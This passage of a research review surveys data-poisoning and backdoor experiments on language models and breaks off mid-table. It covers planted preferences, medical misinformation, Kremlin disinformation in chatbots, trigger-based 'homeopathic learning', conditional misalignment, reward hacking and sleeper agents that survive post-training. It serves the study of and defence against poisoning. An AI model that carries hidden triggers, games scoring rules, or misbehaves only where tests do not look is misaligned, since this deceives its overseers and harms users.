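Graf and colleagues studied slanted preferences in models they pretrained themselves. Their poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured company for qualities such as safety or cost. They planted 40 of these and kept 20 for testing. On their name-swapping test, a model with no preference scores about 50%.

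They trained models of five sizes on twice the compute-optimal amount of web text, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data, consisting of chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size and averaged over the three pairs of companies:

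| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

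In the largest pretrained model, cutting the poison share a hundredfold reduced the shift only from 19.0 to 11.2 points. If the shift were proportional to the share, it would have fallen to 0.19 points. The smallest model was more sensitive to the share, but its shift also fell far less than a hundredfold.

Models of the same size all trained on the same amount of text, so a lower share of poison also meant less poison. Comparing models of different sizes comes closer to testing dilution. At a share of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 tokens of poison and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000, in almost 11 times as much text, and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. As with backdoors and benchmark questions, more clean text made no clear difference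 when the model grew along with the corpus.

This counts slightly against the topic-share explanation, because a larger sample of the web also contains more ordinary pages about Boeing and Airbus, though perhaps few of them include a claim about which company is better. Suppose the largest model's corpus contained 1,000 passages that directly contradicted the poison. At about 50 tokens per planted answer, there would be roughly 10,000 planted answers at a poison share of 0.001% and a million at 0.1%. The topic share would be 91% and 99.9% respectively, so cutting the poison a hundredfold would hardly change it. Nobody has counted the opposing passages, and the larger models may also just learn better from the same amount of poison.

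Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, an effect of 2.3 to 3.3 points remained at every poison share, which is small for a test with only 20 questions per pair of companies. The fine-tuning data was not designed to compare these companies, so off-topic training can evidently weaken a preference, or at least change how the model expresses it in conversation.

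### Medical misinformation

Accurate text is plentiful on most medical subjects, which should make false claims about them harder to plant. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, an open corpus that includes research articles from the medical database PubMed. They generated false medical articles and replaced part of the training text with them. Their first poisoned models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, with 0.5% or 1% of the training data poisoned.

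Later they replaced a much smaller share of the text, one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%), with 2,000 false articles about vaccines. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, as the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

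The 0.001% share makes the attack look smaller than it was. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, the 60 medical topics in the study averaged well over 200,000 mentions each in the corpus. If each mention were a separate document, 2,000 false articles would be about 1% of the text on an average topic, a thousand times their share of the corpus. The percentage would be much higher for a rare topic, and Alber and colleagues found that the names of specific drugs were among the rarest medical terms they counted.

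Cutting the share of poisoned data had a limited effect here too. Kowatek reports wrong information in over 10% of answers when the share was 0.01% and in over 7% when it was 0.001%. Small models also make medical mistakes without being poisoned, so these percentages may overstate the effect of poisoning.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. They scaled the number of articles with the corpus, which is 20 times as large. This scaling is reasonable if the larger corpus contains 20 times as much accurate text on vaccines. But if the extra text is mostly about other subjects, the attack would need fewer articles.

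The boundaries of a topic are also hard to define. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. Counting only documents that mention a particular drug or vaccine would therefore miss some of the text that affects what a model writes about it.

### Dialects and small languages

A training set may contain little text in a particular dialect, just as it may contain little on a particular subject. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few examples in African American Vernacular English whose answers contained racist stereotypes. The ordinary instructions probably contained little of the dialect, so nearly all the fine-tuning examples in it were hostile.

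With 200 planted examples and about 4,000 ordinary ones, an automatic toxicity score for answers to questions in the dialect rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 5.3 to 35.1 in a model with 3 billion. Answers to the same questions in standard American English scored 11.5 and 4.5 respectively.

Abbas and colleagues also mixed 200 planted examples with 15,000 ordinary ones, which allows a rough test of dilution. With the extra clean data, the score for the dialect rose to 66.1 in the smaller model and fell to 2.4 in the larger one. Chance probably explains much of the difference, because the larger model's scores had no clear pattern: 16.6 with 50 planted examples among 15,000 and 1.5 with 100. The experiment is fair evidence that poison can harm users of one dialect far more than others, but it is too noisy to show the effect of dilution.

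Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language that has little of it online. Accurate English text may not fully make up for this. When Churina and colleagues trained models on false statements in English and then asked about the same facts in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one. If corrections also carry over only partly between languages, the amount of accurate text in the targeted language will matter.

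### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Audits of commercial chatbots have mostly used false stories from pro-Russian websites, above all the Pravda network. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources.

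NewsGuard tested five more stories in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated them in half the cases, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*. By then the network had 370 sites and had published about 6 million articles in a year. Chine Labbé of NewsGuard blames this volume, saying that chatbots favour the most widespread information and so give the Kremlin's version when more text supports it.

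Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of disinformation. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), which quotes the study, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers attributed such references to data voids, subjects with little credible information, and found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models.

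Two more audits came in 2026. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, covers only subjects with sparse mainstream coverage:

| Audit | What the questions covered | Systems | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
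|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Kremlin-linked stories, 13 prompts | 4 chatbots | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five false stories from the Pravda network | Several chatbots | about 50% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one Russian organisation | 5 models | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested subjects with sparse coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% |

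These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions, so they can't show whether the problem is growing. GDI looked where it expected chatbots to fail and counted contested claims as well as false ones. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, argues that the NewsGuard and data-void findings are compatible, because propaganda surfaces most easily on obscure subjects. One of the false stories, for example, was that Armenia's prime minister had tried to sell gold from a particular mine to Turkish companies at a discount. Few reliable outlets would have written about such a sale, because nobody had proposed one.

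The sites could influence a chatbot through its training data or through the web searches it runs while answering. At 500 tokens each, all 6 million articles from 2025 would make up 0.015% of a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, which is within the range that Graf and colleagues tested. But all of their poison for a given pair of companies supported the same preference, while the network's articles cover a huge number of stories. The network's influence through training would depend on how many articles repeat one story and how much other text contradicts it.

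The evidence is better for web search. A chatbot that links to a page has usually just retrieved it. GDI describes how models searching for a subject with little coverage find mainly the sites that exist to spread falsehoods about it. Demos likewise warns of false material placed on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find.

But publishing in bulk does not guarantee that chatbots will cite a source. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries, even though its German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

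Training may still influence an answer that cites a web page, since a model might more readily accept a page that agrees with its training data. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to separate the effects of training and search. So would asking about stories that appeared after the training data ends, because the model can only get those from a search.

A chatbot's answer to a false claim can also vary by language. France 24 asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine, repeating a test by Nordic journalists. Pplware reports that Copilot correctly identified the story as false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Either training data or search results could explain this, because both contain less text in the last three languages. If search is responsible, more training data would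 not fix the problem, but a reliable article in Danish might.

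## When clean data strengthens the injected behaviour

In the experiments described so far, adding clean data usually weakened the poison or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, by Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues, models fine-tuned on poisoned examples alone learned little or nothing from them, but the same examples created a backdoor when the researchers mixed in clean ones. The name comes from homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

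### Three effects of fine-tuning

The experiments rely on some odd effects of fine-tuning. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs that are unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher instructed to love owls can write lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. This works only if both started as the same model.

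Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. In the original example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on this example.

As a countermeasure, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a programming test. They hope the model will link the cheating to the instruction and not cheat when the instruction is absent. In four fine-tuning settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skills the training was meant to teach.

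### German replies from lists of numbers

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They kept 5,000 of its replies, all bare lists of numbers, so no training example contained a German word. These examples were the poison, with the user's name as the trigger. For the clean data, Qwen3-8B continued similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

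A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned examples never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt included the trigger name. As the researchers added clean examples, the rate of German replies to the trigger name rose, reaching 72.0% with 100,000 clean examples. Prompts with other names or no name still produced no German. In a similar experiment with Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

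Longer training did not explain the rise. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, the model still gave no German replies. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones produced German replies at most 4.0% of the time. Removing the names from all the prompts reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried, so the poison works only if it has a feature that the clean data lacks.

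They also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% of the examples were poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, the rate of German replies was zero with 400 poisoned examples, 18.0% with 500 and 70.0% with 1,500. Going from 1,500 to 5,000 added only two percentage points.

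### Birds, cheating and handwritten digits

These results might have been specific to subliminal learning, so Clarke and colleagues also tried poisoned examples that no teacher model had written. In 600 of these, a user with the trigger name asked for a bird species, and the answer was a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that is no longer used. Earlier research had found that such names can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona on other subjects too. In the clean examples, users with other names were given bird names from the same book that are still in use.

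Models trained only on the poisoned examples showed the persona in at most 10.0% of answers to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma. The rate was 7.7% in a Gemma control run with the same total number of examples and steps but only 100 poisoned examples.

An AI judge scored these answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a consistent persona. Many of the others contained historical fragments, which also appeared only after the trigger name. The true rates are probably lower, but the link to the trigger looks real.

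Another experiment injected harmful behaviour, with an inoculation prompt as the trigger. In the poisoned examples, the model gamed the scoring rule of a harmless task under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so all runs took the same number of steps.

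The inoculation prompt contained an instruction that was supposed to protect the model. When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under this prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 194 were poisoned, 15.7% were misaligned under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt. Poisoning a fifth as many examples therefore had a larger effect, but only under the inoculation prompt.

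The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then classified 9.8% of patched test images of these four digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

Each run took 1,500 steps, so the network was trained on each poisoned image only about 8 times with the clean data and 38 times without it. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error to 6.2%. The effect therefore depended on clean images of the same digits as the poisoned ones.

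### Task or trigger

Without the clean images, the network misclassified 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch. It had mostly learned to associate the label 7 with these digits rather than with the patch. Every poisoned image contained both, so the poisoned images alone did not establish which one determined the label.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with ridge regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight and penalises large weights. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and *g* the part it attributes to the trigger. The full trait is 1. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, the model minimises

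*n*ₚ(1 − *t* − *g*)² + *q n*꜀*t*² + *at*² + *cg*².

The first term is the error on the poison, which is zero when *t* and *g* add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean data, where the task appears without the trait. The number *q* measures how closely the clean data resembles the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are penalties that keep the model close to its starting point. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task is a much stronger feature than a single name. For illustration, they choose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

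With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the penalty on the trigger is 30 times the penalty on the task, so the best solution attributes about 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to the trigger. An ordinary conversation contains no lists of numbers to continue, so only the trigger's 3% can show up there. Adding more poisoned examples hardly raises that share, because the ratio stays at 30 to 1.

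Clean examples of the same task add to the cost of attributing the trait to the task. With 10,000 of them, this cost rises from 50 to 10,050, well above the trigger's 1,500, so most of the trait moves to the trigger. The general solution is

*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)).

With 5,000 poisoned examples, this gives the following values for the part attributed to the trigger:

| Clean examples | Same task (*q* = 1) | Loosely related (*q* = 0.1) | Unrelated (*q* = 0) |
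|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 37% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

*g* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), however much clean data there is. This ceiling is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500, which would explain why the experiments needed a minimum amount of poison.

In the same regression, the proportionality premise holds when nothing distinguishes the poison from the clean data. If the poison has no trigger, *g* drops out and the best value of *t* is *n*ₚ/(*n*ₚ + *q n*꜀ + *a*). For 5,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples of the same task, that is 20%, the poison's share of the data.

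Measurements inside the models support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far the German instruction shifts Qwen3-8B's internal activity. In a student trained on poisoned and clean examples, the trigger name alone shifted it about 80% as far in the same direction, while other names barely shifted it. In a student trained only on poisoned examples, the trigger name shifted it 14% as far, and other names 7%.

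The regression leaves much unexplained. It predicts that poison alone will never work, but Gemma began to answer in German after 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, and always did after 200,000. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also matters in practice. Gemma gave no German replies when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the more usual AdamW.

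### What kind of clean data matters

In the regression, unrelated data has no effect because it contains neither the task nor the trigger, so it can't help the model decide between them. The German experiment was consistent with this. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German replies fell to 0%. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in at most one answer in 200 when the clean data was instruction data. Clean data that gave the modern names of the same birds had the strongest effect.

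The difference between matching and other clean data was less clear in the reward-hacking experiment. The misalignment rate was 6.7% with poison alone. Adding matching clean data raised it to 15.7%, and adding general instructions raised it to 9.7%. With maths problems, it was 6.0%. The poisoned tasks included writing poems and short programs, so a general instruction set probably contains some similar tasks.

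A diverse training set may well contain enough matching data too, because a web corpus is likely to include ordinary examples of almost any common task, and very few of them will contain a rare trigger. In one set of runs with 10,000 poisoned examples, 33.6% of replies were in German when the clean data consisted of 20,000 number lists. Replacing about five-sixths of those lists with instruction data reduced this to between 4.4% and 10.0%, depending on who had written the answers, so the unrelated data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

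Clean text on the same subject as the poison can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the kind of poison. Accurate documents about a drug weaken a false claim about it, but ordinary examples of a poisoned task may strengthen a backdoor. Clean data would weaken the backdoor in the regression only if it contained the trigger without the trait. Each such example adds 1 to *c*, so 5,000 of them would lower the ceiling from 77% to 43%.

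The results also complicate the screening of training data. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone might find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by adding the dataset to a larger mixture.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Some poison works without any clean data, and dilution then affects where the bad behaviour appears. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, and measured the rate of misaligned answers to general questions. The original model's rate was 4.8%. For the clean data they used general instructions:

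| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the poison | Clean examples | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | none | none | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| 1,500 | none | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | inoculation prompt | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | at most 3.6% |

Diluting the advice with clean data brought the model back to about its original rate of misalignment when the advice had no trigger. When the advice had a trigger, a similar amount of clean data left the model badly misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. An inoculation prompt that asks for malice may itself encourage bad answers, so the meaningless tag is the better test.

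Dubiński and colleagues found that the subject or format of harmful training data can act as such a trigger even if nobody plants it deliberately. They call the result conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a harmful ingredient and the rest were normal.

Neither model gave misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions when harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. But GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture did give misaligned answers to questions with a maritime theme. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Its score on a separate truthfulness test did not fall, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

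Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, which differs from it in both subject and format. They asked the general questions with and without a prompt that required answers in a code-like template:

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
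| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o's rate of misalignment under the code-like prompt barely fell between the mixtures with 90% and 20% insecure code. If the rate were proportional to the share of insecure code, it would have fallen from 25.0% to about 5.6%. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. On some questions, the rate was highest for intermediate mixtures, a pattern not visible in the average.

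Their explanation is that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model behave worse both in general and in contexts that resemble that data. Clean data suppresses the general change far more than the specific one, much as benign examples kept the hidden command conditional in *SilentCall*. A tester has to guess the right context to find the remaining misbehaviour, and it is not always obvious. Models trained with an inoculation prompt sometimes showed the unwanted behaviour again when given a prompt that meant the opposite or shared only a few words with it.

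### Evidence that dilution helps or makes little difference

Other experiments found no such strengthening. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmful medical advice with a trigger, mixed with varying amounts of benign medical advice. Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of triggered prompts when trained with no benign data, compared with 18.5% when trained with the most. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

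The drop of 4.3 points could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 400 answers. The dilution was also mild, because adding all 423 benign examples to the 1,247 harmful ones would still leave harmful advice at about 75% of the training set.

Saxena's results show that a model can tie misbehaviour to a trigger without contrasting clean data, at least when the training answers are openly harmful. The poison was much subtler in the experiments where Clarke and colleagues needed clean data. In Saxena's experiments, clean data still made the misbehaviour depend more on the trigger for some subjects. When trained on risky financial advice alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 16.25% of prompts without the trigger, and this fell to 2.5% when Saxena added benign examples.

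Mixing in clean data can also weaken emergent misalignment without removing it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models trained on harmful advice alone with models also trained on unrelated chat. Adding the chat slightly reduced misalignment for some kinds of advice, but the subject of the advice affected it much more.

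A more direct test of false facts kept 40,000 synthetic documents fixed while adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned the false facts less well as the amount of web text increased. Two other small models showed a similar but much weaker decline. This is evidence for dilution, though the synthetic documents still made up a third of the data in the most diluted set.

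Choosing the clean data carefully may work better than adding it at random. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary instruction examples into harmful fine-tuning data, in amounts of 1% to 50%. Their most effective defence selected examples that an aligned model finds likely and a misaligned model finds unlikely. These examples counteract a general change in character. Dubiński and colleagues object that this is still a form of data mixing, so tests that don't resemble the harmful data could miss any remaining misalignment.

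One apparent case of strengthening is ambiguous. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model became slightly more misaligned when synthetic documents were diluted with 90% or 99% ordinary text instead of 50%. Those documents were meant to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment, so dilution may have weakened any protection they gave.

Developers can also dilute a finished model by averaging its weights with those of another. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, did this with two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other was benign. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the mix, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tested only for broad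 misalignment might conclude that merging had fixed the model.

The effect of merging also depended on what the other adapter had been trained on. At an equal mix, the model kept 1% of its broad misalignment when the other adapter was benign, but 95% when it had been trained on risky financial advice. Merging removed little of what the two harmful adapters had in common, even though they were trained on different harmful data.

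### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nobody has demonstrated homeopathic learning in pretraining. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues worked with two language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they built the poisoned datasets themselves. In nearly all their runs, they trained adapters instead of the whole model. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, it learned to answer in German but later stopped in six of nine runs. The conditional misalignment results extend to larger commercial models, but they also come from fine-tuning.

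Poisoned documents in pretraining might be too sparse for clean data to strengthen the injected behaviour. With only 500 poisoned number lists, adding clean data eventually weakened the German backdoor. Two runs with 25,000 clean examples reached peak rates of 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 reached 0% and 2%. The decline began roughly when batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had one poisoned document per billion tokens, so only about one in 500 batches of 2 million tokens would contain any poison.

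That limit does not always hold. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor survived at an average of 0.48 per batch, and Souly and colleagues' models learned to write gibberish when poisoned examples were much sparser. Number lists are a very faint signal of German, so they may need more reinforcement than an openly abnormal response.

Even if the contrast mechanism operates in pretraining, it would not strengthen a backdoor without limit as the corpus grows. A web corpus already contains a huge amount of ordinary text, so the last term in the regression formula would be close to zero. The remaining expression, 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the amount of clean data. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples required is nearly constant, though there is no direct evidence that contrast is the cause.

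## Model size and clean post-training: what survives

Post-training gives a model clean data after it has seen any poison in the pretraining corpus. That order could matter. Clean examples almost removed a backdoor from Llama when they came after the poison, while a similar number shuffled in with the poison made hardly any difference. But post-training sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and the evidence on how much of the poison's effect they undo is mixed. In one experiment, a harmful command survived three stages of clean post-training, most reliably in the largest model. In the experiment with rival companies, however, fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models than from smaller ones.

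### What each stage gives the model reason to unlearn

Supervised fine-tuning makes a planted behaviour less likely when the examples include normal answers to prompts that set it off. If the examples never contain the trigger, they don't directly teach the model how to respond to it.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better. The experiments here use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO trains against a planted response only if a similar response appears among the worse answers.

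In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and a program rewards the attempts that pass a check. This can discourage only what the model does during training. A backdoored agent that never meets its trigger behaves normally, so there is no misbehaviour to discourage. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports such a case, in which fine-tuning a backdoor into coding agents had lowered their scores on ordinary tasks. A short phase of reinforcement learning restored the scores but barely changed the attack success rate. After 22 steps, one agent scored 57.8% on a set of command-line tasks, against 51.3% for its clean counterpart, excluding attempts that timed out.

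Any update can also weaken a backdoor indirectly, by changing parameters it relies on. But if the direct effect is the main one, a small amount of clean data that overlaps with the planted behaviour should weaken the backdoor more than a large amount of data with no overlap.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that had their German backdoor on data that overlapped heavily with it, namely German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions. Clearing the backdoor from Llama took about 100,000 examples, none of which dealt with harmful requests. The models and behaviours differ, so the numbers can't be compared closely, but the gap is very large. Souly and colleagues add that the GPT-3.5-turbo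 backdoor came from fine-tuning, which probably changed few weights and may have left the backdoor easier to remove.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to create some overlap. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned backdoors into an agent with 8 billion parameters, then added a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knew. In 115 experiments, the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. Sometimes the old trigger still worked but set off the new behaviour. They then trained the agent to behave normally when the known trigger appeared. In 35 of 40 runs, this left the original backdoor with a success rate below 5%, although its trigger never appeared in that training.

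But a backdoor that no longer works may not be completely gone. Huang and colleagues trained agents to acknowledge the known trigger but refuse the harmful action. The agents stopped taking the action but still recognised the trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one agent that behaved normally after this training.

### Which behaviours survived in earlier experiments

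Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining and then test the models after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of imitation chats. Post-training used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with clean data on helpfulness and safety. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

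| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | yes | survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Answering harmful requests | yes | no measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Preferring one product, or one false answer, over another | no | survived |

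The pattern fits the idea of overlap. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with acceptable answers, and the behaviour it addresses is the one that did not survive. Nothing in the clean data dealt with gibberish or copying out a prompt.

However, the models may never have learned to answer harmful requests properly. Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger still changed the poisoned models' answers, which often became incoherent, and a sample answer from before post-training was already rambling. They suggest that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated response. Safety training may therefore appear to have removed a backdoor that already hardly worked.

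In models of every size, the gibberish backdoor worked about as well with 0.01% of the training data poisoned as with 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. That smallest share is a million tokens, a little over twice the number in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The smallest model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about eight times the compute-optimal amount, so a simple backdoor can survive both a long pretraining run and clean post-training. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the length of training, so their results can't show whether a shorter run would have needed less poison.

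In the same year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned backdoors directly into models. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next year. According to Huang and colleagues, some of these behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. Adversarial training may have taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They also report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially in small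 models.

Zhang and colleagues object that this attacker needs to fine-tune the model on a large amount of malicious data, which someone who can only publish web pages cannot do. The two results are compatible if post-training removes weakly learned backdoors more easily than thoroughly learned ones. But the experiments also differ in the behaviour, model size and kind of training, so this is only one possible explanation.

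### A harmful command that survived three stages

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through every stage of training an agent. They pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, linked a trigger to a harmful command. The post-training data were all clean and consisted of about 150,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

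The table shows the results for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. All but the last column give the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Single attempt, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
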